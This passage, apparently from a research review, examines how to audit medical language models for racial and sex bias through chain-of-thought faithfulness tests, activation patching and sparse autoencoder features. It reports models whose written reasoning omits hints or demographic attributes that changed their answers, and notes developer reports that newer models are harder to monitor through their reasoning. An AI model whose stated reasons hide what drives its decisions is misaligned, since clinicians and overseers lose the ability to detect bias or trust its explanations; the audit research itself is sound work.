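- To detect information hidden in the exact wording, they paraphrase the chain and see whether performance drops.

Testers can also edit the question, as in a counterfactual audit, and check whether the chain and the answer both respond.

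### Tests with hidden hints

Turpin and colleagues made the cue test well known in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning short at different points on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer each time. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, and rewording it made little difference, so the benefit apparently came from its content. A model's reliance on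 its written reasoning therefore depends heavily on the task, and is probably lower for questions the model can answer from memory.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the cue test to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in metadata. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

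Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found considerably better acknowledgement rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. However, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, and a doctor may see only the final answer. The rates also depend on the method used to classify the text. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

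Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete. They generated many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentioned the hint. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance reached nearly 90% for one small model at $k=16$. For hints in metadata or visual markers, increasing $k$ barely raised the chance.

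The 90% figure offers limited reassurance because it counts a mention in any of several attempts. If a model mentions a hint with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach 89% after 16 attempts. A doctor normally reads one chain, and if it omits race, it is as unhelpful for detecting racial bias as a false explanation. The objection is stronger as a defence of what the chain does say. Zaman and Srivastava also found that hints could change the answer partly by changing the chain, even when the chain never mentioned them, as race does in the forearm example.

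Developers' reports suggest that the newest models are becoming harder to check by reading their written reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed a "substantial decrease" in how well others could monitor it through its chain of thought. It could also complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. These reports mostly concern dangerous behaviour by AI agents rather than bias in medicine, and none of the three companies publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

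### Social bias missing from the reasons

Hints are artificial, so they can't show how often reasoning omits a person's race or sex. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in hiring, loans and university admissions. It called an attribute a hidden bias if changing it shifted a model's decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Merely repeating the attribute did not count as citing it.

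Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when the application mentioned a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the reasoning described the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version but as outweighed by good credit in the other. In hiring, several models showed hidden effects of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black applicants. The small racial shifts in Young and Matthews's pain audit were in the same direction.

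Models sometimes mentioned such attributes in their reasoning. Across the three tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues reported no hidden bias for many combinations of model and attribute, and in 83% of these it was because the written reasoning openly cited the attribute. Reading the reasoning would therefore have revealed many influences but missed others.

Without relying on the models' explanations, the method also found attributes that earlier researchers had not tested, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the applicant's writing. Another language model read 30 applications for each task and proposed attributes that might matter, which the researchers then checked with swap tests. An auditor of clinical notes could use the same approach to find attributes that nobody had thought to test.

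### Comparing what a model cites with what changes its answer

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this comparison into a score. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or vital signs, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept $C$ is the average difference between the model's answers to the original question $x$ and to the rewritten versions $x'$:

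$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x')\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of rewritten versions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. Changing "white" to "Black" in the forearm note gives 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19. The researchers then count how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these rates, so it is high when explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects.

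The first test used questions that Turpin and colleagues had adapted to provoke social bias. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the model must say who is generally incompetent or answer that this is undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" when the question mentioned wealth, explaining that the question was ambiguous, but it often chose the man who had asked for help when wealth was removed.

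Matton and colleagues attribute this pattern to safety training that discourages answers about social groups. So an explanation can omit the influence of precautions against bias as well as the influence of bias. Young and Matthews suspect that training models to be careful about race causes small shifts in care. If so, explanations in medicine could have similar omissions.

The medical test used 30 exam questions describing patients, with 50 responses to each version of a question. The faithfulness scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three scores are uncertain; the 90% interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.05 to 0.65. In one question, a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder collapses at cheerleading practice, and the model must choose her long-term treatment. The table shows how much each piece of information affected the answer and how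 often the explanations cited it.

| Information | Effect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cited by Claude | Effect, GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's explanation sounds medically reasonable, but it would probably lead a doctor checking the answer to look again at the vital signs. The patient's mental status affected the answer more than four times as much.

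The medical questions did not show models hiding demographic bias. Demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and the models seldom cited them in their explanations, as one would expect if the explanations were faithful. But the researchers removed those details rather than changing them from one group to another, so they did not test whether a Black patient and a white patient would get the same answer. All three models are also old by late-2026 standards.

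### A large audit of medical reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (August 2026) reported a much larger test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. It covered 14 models, four sets of medical multiple-choice questions and about 364,000 responses. They devised 30 kinds of edit. Seventeen altered the model's written reasoning, for example by cutting it short, deleting a step or changing a number. The other 13 altered the question, for example by swapping the patient's age or sex, changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or replacing "acute" with "chronic".

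In one case, Xu and colleagues changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B's chain of thought still referred to the acute form, and the model's answer stayed the same. They call this combination chain decoupling. Their main measure, the Chain-Decoupling Rate, is the share of edits that the chain does not reflect and that leave the answer unchanged. They calculated it for the 11 models whose chains they had stored, using edits to age, sex, negation and severity.

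| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain registers the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The Chain-Decoupling Rate was 72.9%. The researchers counted a chain as reflecting an edit if it contained the new word, or any negation if the edit had added one. Compared with human labels, this rule missed few real cases but produced many false ones. Using a language model to judge meaning instead gave nearly the same rate, 74.3%.

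Two further tests seemed to confirm that the chains had little effect. Editing the chain changed accuracy by a median of about zero, and by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. Among the nine open-weight general and medical models, asking for reasoning gave no better accuracy than asking for a direct answer, with a median difference of −0.4 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning is largely "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer.

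Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions without knowing which models were involved. For 98.5% of the questions, neither clinician thought the edit had clearly made the original answer wrong. This figure includes questions that at least one clinician found ambiguous; both chose "no shift" for 60.4%. One clinician judged 5.6% of the edited questions semantically invalid and the other 26.9%, perhaps because the edits followed fixed rules. For instance, the age rule changes any adult up to 60 into a child of 5 or 12 or a person of 75 or 85, regardless of the rest of the question.

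The clinicians also assessed 75 cases in which an edit had changed a model's answer. One judged 17.3% of the changes harmful and the other 33.3%. Both judged the same ten changes (13.3%) harmful.

### What the audit can support

The clinicians' review weakens the case for the main measure. If the original answer remains defensible after nearly every edit, keeping it is usually not an error. A high Chain-Decoupling Rate is then a fault only if the chain should have mentioned the edit, and often it should not. For example, a chain about which drug prevents altitude sickness need not mention that the patient is now a woman. If the measure were applied to race in the forearm note, a fair model would recommend morphine for both patients and discuss only the fracture, the pain and the allergies. The measure would penalise this ideal response with a Chain-Decoupling Rate of 100%.

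The cases in which the answer changed are more informative about bias. They make up 19.5% of the total, and in 85% of them the written reasoning showed no sign of the edit. The figure is still 85% when the two models with the most changed answers are left out.

Some of the changes counted in this figure probably had nothing to do with what the edit meant. Xu and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that the patient drinks three cups of coffee a day. In all nine open-weight models, both general and medical, these additions changed the answer more often than swaps of age or sex did. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 34% for irrelevant sentences and 19% for demographic swaps. The comparison isn't exact, since demographic swaps work only on questions that describe a patient. Still, it suggests many of these models change their answers after almost any alteration, and no chain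 of thought could give a sensible reason for that.

The chain edits don't show that the written reasoning is irrelevant to the answers either. Accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. In Qwen2.5-14B, cutting the chain short changed 17% of answers, while inserting a neutral sentence changed only 1%. Truncation had the larger effect in all seven models for which Xu and colleagues report both figures, so the later steps of a chain apparently affect some answers. The models also continued writing after each edit, which gave them a chance to undo its effect.

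The choice of models and questions limits the result further. The 72.9% rate comes from 11 models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. The researchers could not calculate the rate for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 because they had saved only those models' answers. Exam questions with four options may need little written reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues found for school science. The edits covered age and sex but not race.

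Xu and colleagues distinguish a decorative chain from an unfaithful one, which would also have to misdescribe how the model reached its answer. They do not claim to have shown unfaithfulness, although a quick reading of their title could suggest otherwise. The finding is narrower than the headline rate suggests, but it still matters for bias. On medical exam questions, these models often reach the same answer when the chain is damaged or removed. When a change to the patient's description is followed by a different answer, the chain usually doesn't mention the change. A doctor who finds no reference to race in a chain therefore has little reason to conclude that race played no part.

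### Using written reasoning to find leads

A chain of reasoning that mentions race is more useful than one that doesn't. If a model writes that Black patients tolerate pain better, the doctor has found a false and harmful claim, whether or not it changed the choice of drug. The claim could also influence colleagues who read it in the record. An audit that checks only the model's answers would miss the claim if both patients got morphine.

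Such claims are difficult to find automatically. Purkayastha and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the explanations each model gave for the same case with and without the patient's race and sex. It flagged 3,128 possible stereotypes, or 58% of the comparisons, although only about a fifth of the answers had changed. More than 60% of the flags fell into a category called "Other", and no clinician checked any of them.

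In one case, the study's opening phrase described a 45-year-old white male, but the patient was a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The model's answer changed, and GPT-4o mini flagged the explanation as possibly reflecting a stereotype about men and tumours. The contradictory description could just as well have caused the change. A flag like this gives an auditor something to test but is not in itself evidence of bias.

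An auditor can use further swaps to test a lead, such as the difference in diagnosis that Wong found. Generating many chains of thought for each note makes leads easier to find, because a stereotype about race may appear in only a few of them and a single chain could miss it.

Comparing chains across two versions of a note can reveal a difference even if no chain mentions race. In the forearm example, the severe-pain chain appears in 75% of runs for the white patient and 37.5% for the Black patient. Each chain looks acceptable on its own, but the two frequencies show that race changed the reasons as well as the drug. The auditor could then attach chains written for the white patient to the Black patient's note and let the model finish. If the morphine rate rose from 40% to 70%, race would be affecting the answer through the written reasoning. If it stayed at 40%, race would be affecting the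 answer in some other way.

This experiment requires access to the model's full reasoning and a way to replace it. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning, one being that competitors could use it to train their own models. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and independent evaluators.

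## Changing a model's internal state to find patient sex and race

Researchers can swap a model's activations between two patients' notes, much as an auditor can swap chains of thought. The activations may carry information that the written reasons omit. In the forearm example, swapping them could show where information from the race word affects the choice of drug, and perhaps how to prevent that effect.

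### Information a model contains and information it uses

A common way to look for race inside a model is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, used probes of the form

$$P(\text{race}=c\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(W^{\mathsf T}h+b)_c$$

where $h$ is the residual-stream vector after the final layer, averaged over all positions, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. If the probe predicts race well on new text, $h$ must contain information about race. The model may have an innocent use for that information, such as copying the patient's description into a discharge letter, and may ignore it when choosing a drug.

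Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that language models imitating survey respondents also contained good information about demographic groups but hardly used it. A probe on a single attention head came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did. But replacing the respondent's entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

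To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of those with white-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. They then calculated the average difference between the two groups' activations and added 40 times that difference to a middle layer. Nearly all of the 32 approved white applicants in this test were then denied. A difference calculated from two sets of names of the same race had a much weaker effect, so the original difference did carry information about race.

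Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair outputs can hide a bias that someone could exploit. That may be true, but the experiment shows only that race can be made to affect the model's outputs, which doesn't establish that the model was already using it. A stronger test would be to find a gap between racial groups in ordinary use, then check whether removing the model's internal information about race closes it.

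### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with sentences about landmarks. For the forearm note it would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the white patient's note.
2. Store the activation of one component, such as the MLP output in layer 10 at the word "man".
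3. Run the model on the Black patient's note, but put the stored activation in place of the one the model computes there.

Without the patch, the model gives the Black patient morphine in 40% of runs. Suppose the patch raises this to 60%. The logit difference between morphine and acetaminophen then rises from −0.41 to 0.41. This increase is about 65% of the 1.25 gap between the two patients, so the component patched at that position would seem to carry much of the effect of race.

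Researchers repeat this for many layers and positions to build a map. Replacing the vector for "Black" with the one for "white" before the first layer always makes the two runs identical, and replacing the last position's vector after the final layer always copies the answer, so the informative results are the ones in between. Makelov and colleagues note that normally inactive components may take over the role of a patched one, so a patch with no effect is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

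### Where OLMo represents a patient's sex and race

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied this method to medicine in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to write short descriptions of invented patients, a task in which GPT-4 had already shown strong stereotypes. For each disease, they ran ten prompts 100 times each. In OLMo's descriptions, 98% of patients with sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis were women, compared with about 64% and 76% in American studies.

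To find where OLMo represents sex, they ran it on the sentence "The patient is Male" and stored the MLP activations at the word "Male". They inserted these into the same layers of the vignette prompt, one layer and position at a time, and calculated a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_*(\text{Male})-p(\text{Male})}{1-p(\text{Male})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the word "Male" before the patch and $p_*$ is the probability after it. If a patch raised the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the score would be 0.47 / 0.94 = 0.5, because the increase would be half of the largest one possible.

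Across six diseases for which OLMo over-represented women, the effect was concentrated in layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name. But inserting the activation there at its normal size did not change the patients from female to male. Ahsan and colleagues had to multiply it by at least 2, and then every patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis was male. In the example they print, the medical history stayed much the same.

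The patch also worked with activations from diseases that only one sex gets. When scaled, the activation at "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer made the patients male, although that prompt never stated a sex. The activation from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without scaling. Multiplied by 5, the "prostate" activation also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar jobs. OLMo therefore seems to have a fairly general representation of sex that it uses in both medical and other text.

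Race was harder to locate. OLMo made 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, 10% white, 2% Black and 1% Hispanic. Patches in both layer 4 and layers 18 to 20 changed these shares, but how well they worked depended on the race the researchers tried to insert. The table gives the share of hepatitis B patients who had the intended race after the patch.

| Intended race | Layer 4 | Layer 4, doubled | Layers 3–5 | Layer 19 | Layers 18–20 |
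|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72% | 88% | 8% | 18% | 45% |
| White | 13% | 48% | 57% in a wider window, 48% here | 17% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 98% | 99% | 20% | 1% | 98% |

The wider window for white patients covered layers 1 to 7. Patching more layers sometimes helped a lot, as with Hispanic patients in layers 18 to 20, and sometimes undid the effect, as with Black patients in layers 3 to 5. No combination made more than 61% of the patients white. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that OLMo's representation of race is more spread out than its representation of sex.

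### From invented patients to clinical judgements

Ahsan and colleagues next tested whether these representations could affect a judgement about risk. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women that mentioned anxiety but not depression, and replaced words such as "she" with "patient". They then used patching to assign a sex or a race, and asked OLMo whether the patient was at risk of depression.

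Averaged over four wordings of the question, OLMo judged patients to be at risk 3.5 percentage points (± 2.2) more often when the patch made them female than when it made them male. It judged patients to be at risk 8.25 points (± 5.8) more often when the patch made them Black than when it made them white. When the researchers stated the group in the prompt instead, the gaps were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race, so an ordinary counterfactual audit would have found the sex gap just as well. The larger racial gap under patching might point to a bias that the explicit wording conceals, but the figure is too uncertain to show this. Doctors also diagnose depression more often in women than in men, so the sex gap may partly reflect epidemiology.

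The experiment doesn't show that layer 18's representation of sex at the disease name affects the judgement of risk, because for the depression test Ahsan and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, not the MLP activation at the disease name. The model may not use the patient's sex for a clinical decision in the same place where researchers can change it. Makelov and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hase and colleagues that editing a layer could change a fact in the model's output whether or not the layer stored that fact.

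Hu and colleagues asked three models to classify patients as white, Black or Asian from real clinical notes that gave only indirect clues to race, such as mention of an interpreter. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients Asian. They then looked for MLP neurons whose outputs pointed in the same direction as a race probe, and forced those outputs to point the opposite way.

In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the neurons associated with "Asian" corrected all 27 cases in which the model had mistaken a white patient for an Asian one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the suppression left only two answers to choose from. In Llama, the neurons with higher average activity had less influence on the answer, which is another reason not to assume that a model uses information just because it is present. Hu and colleagues did not test whether any of these neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

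### Removing race from admissions and hiring decisions

Two studies outside medicine started with a racial gap in a model's decisions and tried to remove it from the inside. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used invented university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. They looked for a race subspace, a set of directions in the model's activations that carries race and little else. If $H(t)$ is one applicant's activation and $H(s)$ is another's, the patch is

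$$H(t)'=P_R^{\perp}H(t)+P_R H(s)$$

where $P_R$ keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. A search procedure called distributed alignment search adjusted the subspace until this patch had the same effect on decisions as swapping the names. In Gemma 2B, the two agreed for up to 85% of new admissions cases.

To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the race part of each applicant's activation with the average over all races. Their bias score ranges from 0, when applicants with the same qualifications always get the same decision regardless of race, to a maximum of 50. The table shows the score for Gemma, with the change in the overall acceptance rate in brackets. The last two columns show controls in which they removed a random subspace or averaged the whole activation.

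| Test of the admissions subspace | Original | Race averaged | Random subspace removed | Everything averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 (+5.0) | 0.00 (−55.4) | 11.94 (−0.8) |
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Admissions, bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |

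In the original admissions task, averaging race more than halved the bias and changed the acceptance rate only slightly. Removing a random subspace gave a perfect bias score, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone, so a low bias score means little without the acceptance rate.

Nguyen and Tan count the transfer to hiring as a success, though the random control did nearly as well. The method failed when they presented the same information as a bulleted list, because Gemma then rejected almost every applicant. When the application stated the applicant's race outright, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as averaging race. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the method reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring, and it transferred even less well than in Gemma.

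Karvonen and Marks (2025) had much better results in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They calculated the average difference in activations between groups in a set of artificial decision problems, which gave one direction for race and one for sex in each layer. They then set every activation to the midpoint between the groups along each direction. For example, if the group averages along the race direction were 1 and 3, they would set every activation to 2 along that direction.

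They tested this on real résumés with four open models of 12 to 27 billion parameters. Adding details about the employer created a gap in interview rates, which reached 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates in Mistral Small 24B. The edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test and usually to under 1. It also worked with different employers, with instructions to interview only the top 10% of candidates, and when the only clue to race was a college, such as Morehouse, which is historically Black.

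This is stronger evidence that the models used race than Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment provides, because the gap was already there and removing the race and sex directions nearly closed it. The edit had little effect on general ability in three of the models, whose scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Gemma-3 12B's score fell by 3.7 points.

Several differences could explain why one method transferred so much better, but neither study shows which ones do. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited two directions at every layer and position. Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions at one layer and one position, which could easily have disturbed more than race.

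Clinical notes may be more difficult. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one gender word altered the answer about hypertension in 53.5% of cases. They tried two existing methods that add a correction to the activations. One fixed only 3 more answers than it spoiled, and the other only 19 more.

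Sakib and colleagues' own method tracks how the model's preference between "yes" and "no" changes from layer to layer, then adjusts the final logits for selected notes. It gained 146 answers on the same notes, but the gender word still changed 38.0% of the answers about hypertension. Sakib and colleagues did not test Karvonen and Marks's edit, which might have done better.

Even a reliable edit would need limits in medicine, where a patient's sex is often relevant. Setting sex to a midpoint throughout a model could hide the possibility that a patient with abdominal pain is pregnant. A hospital could use such an edit for decisions about pain relief for fractures and leave it off for most diagnoses.

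### Unnatural states and dormant routes

An intervention can push a model into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of an activation at (1, 0) with the second coordinate of one at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They found that three common types of intervention also moved activations in real models away from their natural range.

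Such a shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, and these may produce the output the researchers expected. Scaling increases this risk. Ahsan and colleagues doubled their activations, and Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied their difference by up to 40. When Hu and colleagues raised their factor from 5 to 20, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Unknown" in 63% of cases.

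Ahsan and colleagues checked for damage by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. The patient descriptions had about the same perplexity under a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, after patching as before. Descriptions from a deliberately destructive patch had an average perplexity of 15.54. This check makes severe damage unlikely, but a fluent description can still contain medical errors or come from an unnatural internal state. Grant and colleagues propose, as a first step, a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones.

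Makelov and colleagues identified a subtler problem, which can arise when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively, and adds the results. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third number. The first number has no effect because it is multiplied by 0, and the second is dormant because it is always 0.

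Suppose researchers patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that combines the first two hidden numbers equally. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, so the direction seems to represent the input, although the network never uses it that way. A race direction could similarly mislead researchers by changing the drug through a pathway that is inactive when the model reads real notes.

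They found a likely case in GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires choosing between two names. Patching one direction in an MLP layer removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names, although patching the entire layer did not reduce it at all. When they took out the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

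Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects sound explanations. They apply it to the third number in the three-number network, which does carry the input. The patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly classify that direction as an illusion. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about how networks spread information over many units. Their example shows that a direction can fail the test and still be relevant, but it doesn't show that a successful patch reveals the route the model normally takes.

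The dispute affects some of the race and sex studies more than others. Ahsan and colleagues replaced whole MLP activations in the vignette task, so this problem does not directly affect that result. Nguyen and Tan used the same search procedure that had produced the misleading direction in GPT-2, but they applied it in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. How an edit produces its effect matters to someone who wants to explain why a Black patient got acetaminophen, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to equalise decisions, provided that the edit works on new cases.

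Control interventions help with both problems. If a random direction of the same size, or a difference between two sets of white names, changes the decision as much as the race direction does, the effect probably has little to do with race.

### Who can run these experiments

All of these interventions require access to the model's internal computations. Ahsan and colleagues chose OLMo because GPT-4 is closed, even though Epic, a major supplier of health-record software, had already built GPT-4 into its platform. Karvonen and Marks compared outputs to find racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they could test their internal edit only on open models. A hospital that uses a model through a company's service also lacks this access, so it would have to rely on the developer, or on outsiders with the developer's permission, to patch an activation.

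A hospital could run an open model on its own computers and study that instead, but the results might not apply to the product its doctors use. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, adding the race difference mainly turned white applicants' approvals into denials in Gemma-3, while in Qwen2.5 the interventions worked best on Black applicants. The layers that responded were in the middle of Gemma-3 but near the end of Qwen2.5.

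## Tracing internal features on the way to an answer

To remove race and sex from a model's activations, Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for them. A sparse autoencoder instead splits each activation into components called features, and researchers work out afterwards what each one represents. If a feature represents race, researchers can see which words in a note activate it and test whether it changes the model's answer.

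### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns it into a score for each feature, and there are usually more features than numbers in $x$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$ from the few features left in $z$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. The limit on active features reflects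 the idea that a large body of text covers many concepts while any one passage covers only a few.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0) for pain, (0, 1) for fracture and (0.6, 0.8) for painful fracture. With $K=1$ and no offsets, the activation (3, 4) gets scores of 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps only the highest-scoring feature, painful fracture, and reconstructs the activation exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). But three units of pain plus four of fracture would give the same activation. The features are therefore one possible description of what the model computed, and a different autoencoder might produce another.

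### Labels that fail on clinical text

A feature is at first identified only by a number. To label it, researchers usually show a language model some passages that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. They can check the label by asking a language model to use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

A label of this kind depends on the passages used to write it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), who also worked on the OLMo study, ran into this problem with Google's Gemma-2 models in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital discharge summaries it was often active on aortic and mitral valve replacements. Another feature, supposedly about highway development,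 responded to words such as "bypass" and had to do with blood flow.

These labels were partly right. The first feature seems to respond to replacing parts, which in general text are mostly machine parts. Ahsan and Wallace had Llama-3.1-70B write new labels from clinical passages, and it relabeled the vehicle feature as one for medical procedures and replacements. A developer looking for bias also has to label features from clinical text, because a feature that looks harmless in general text may respond to something else in a hospital record.

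### A race feature in discharge summaries

Ahsan and Wallace studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, using existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features for a middle layer of each model. They ran the models on MIMIC-III discharge summaries from adults who had reported their race as white or Black, and recorded each feature's highest value in each summary. They then trained a simple classifier to predict race from those values, with a penalty that encouraged it to rely on few features.

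Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, yet in both models the most predictive feature was one that Llama labelled as referring to African-American ethnicity. That feature alone distinguished Black from white patients with an area under the curve of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

These figures don't prove that the feature picks up indirect clues to race. If one patient in ten was Black and every mention of race concerned a Black patient, those mentions alone could produce an area of about 0.7. If half the patients were Black, the same mentions could produce an area of only 0.54. The passages that activated the feature most strongly are better evidence. Some contained "Black" or "African-American", and others mentioned preterm labour or high blood pressure in pregnancy, both of which are more common among Black patients in the United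 States. But the feature also activated strongly on cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

Few people would guess that a model groups a patient's time in jail with the patient's race, so reading the passages that activate the feature could give an auditor a new swap to try. But the passages don't show whether the feature affects any clinical answer.

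### Steering the prediction of belligerence

To find out whether the feature had any effect, Ahsan and Wallace raised it artificially. They gave the models short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then explain. If $r$ is the race feature and $z_{\max}$ is the largest feature activation for that input, steering changes only that feature:

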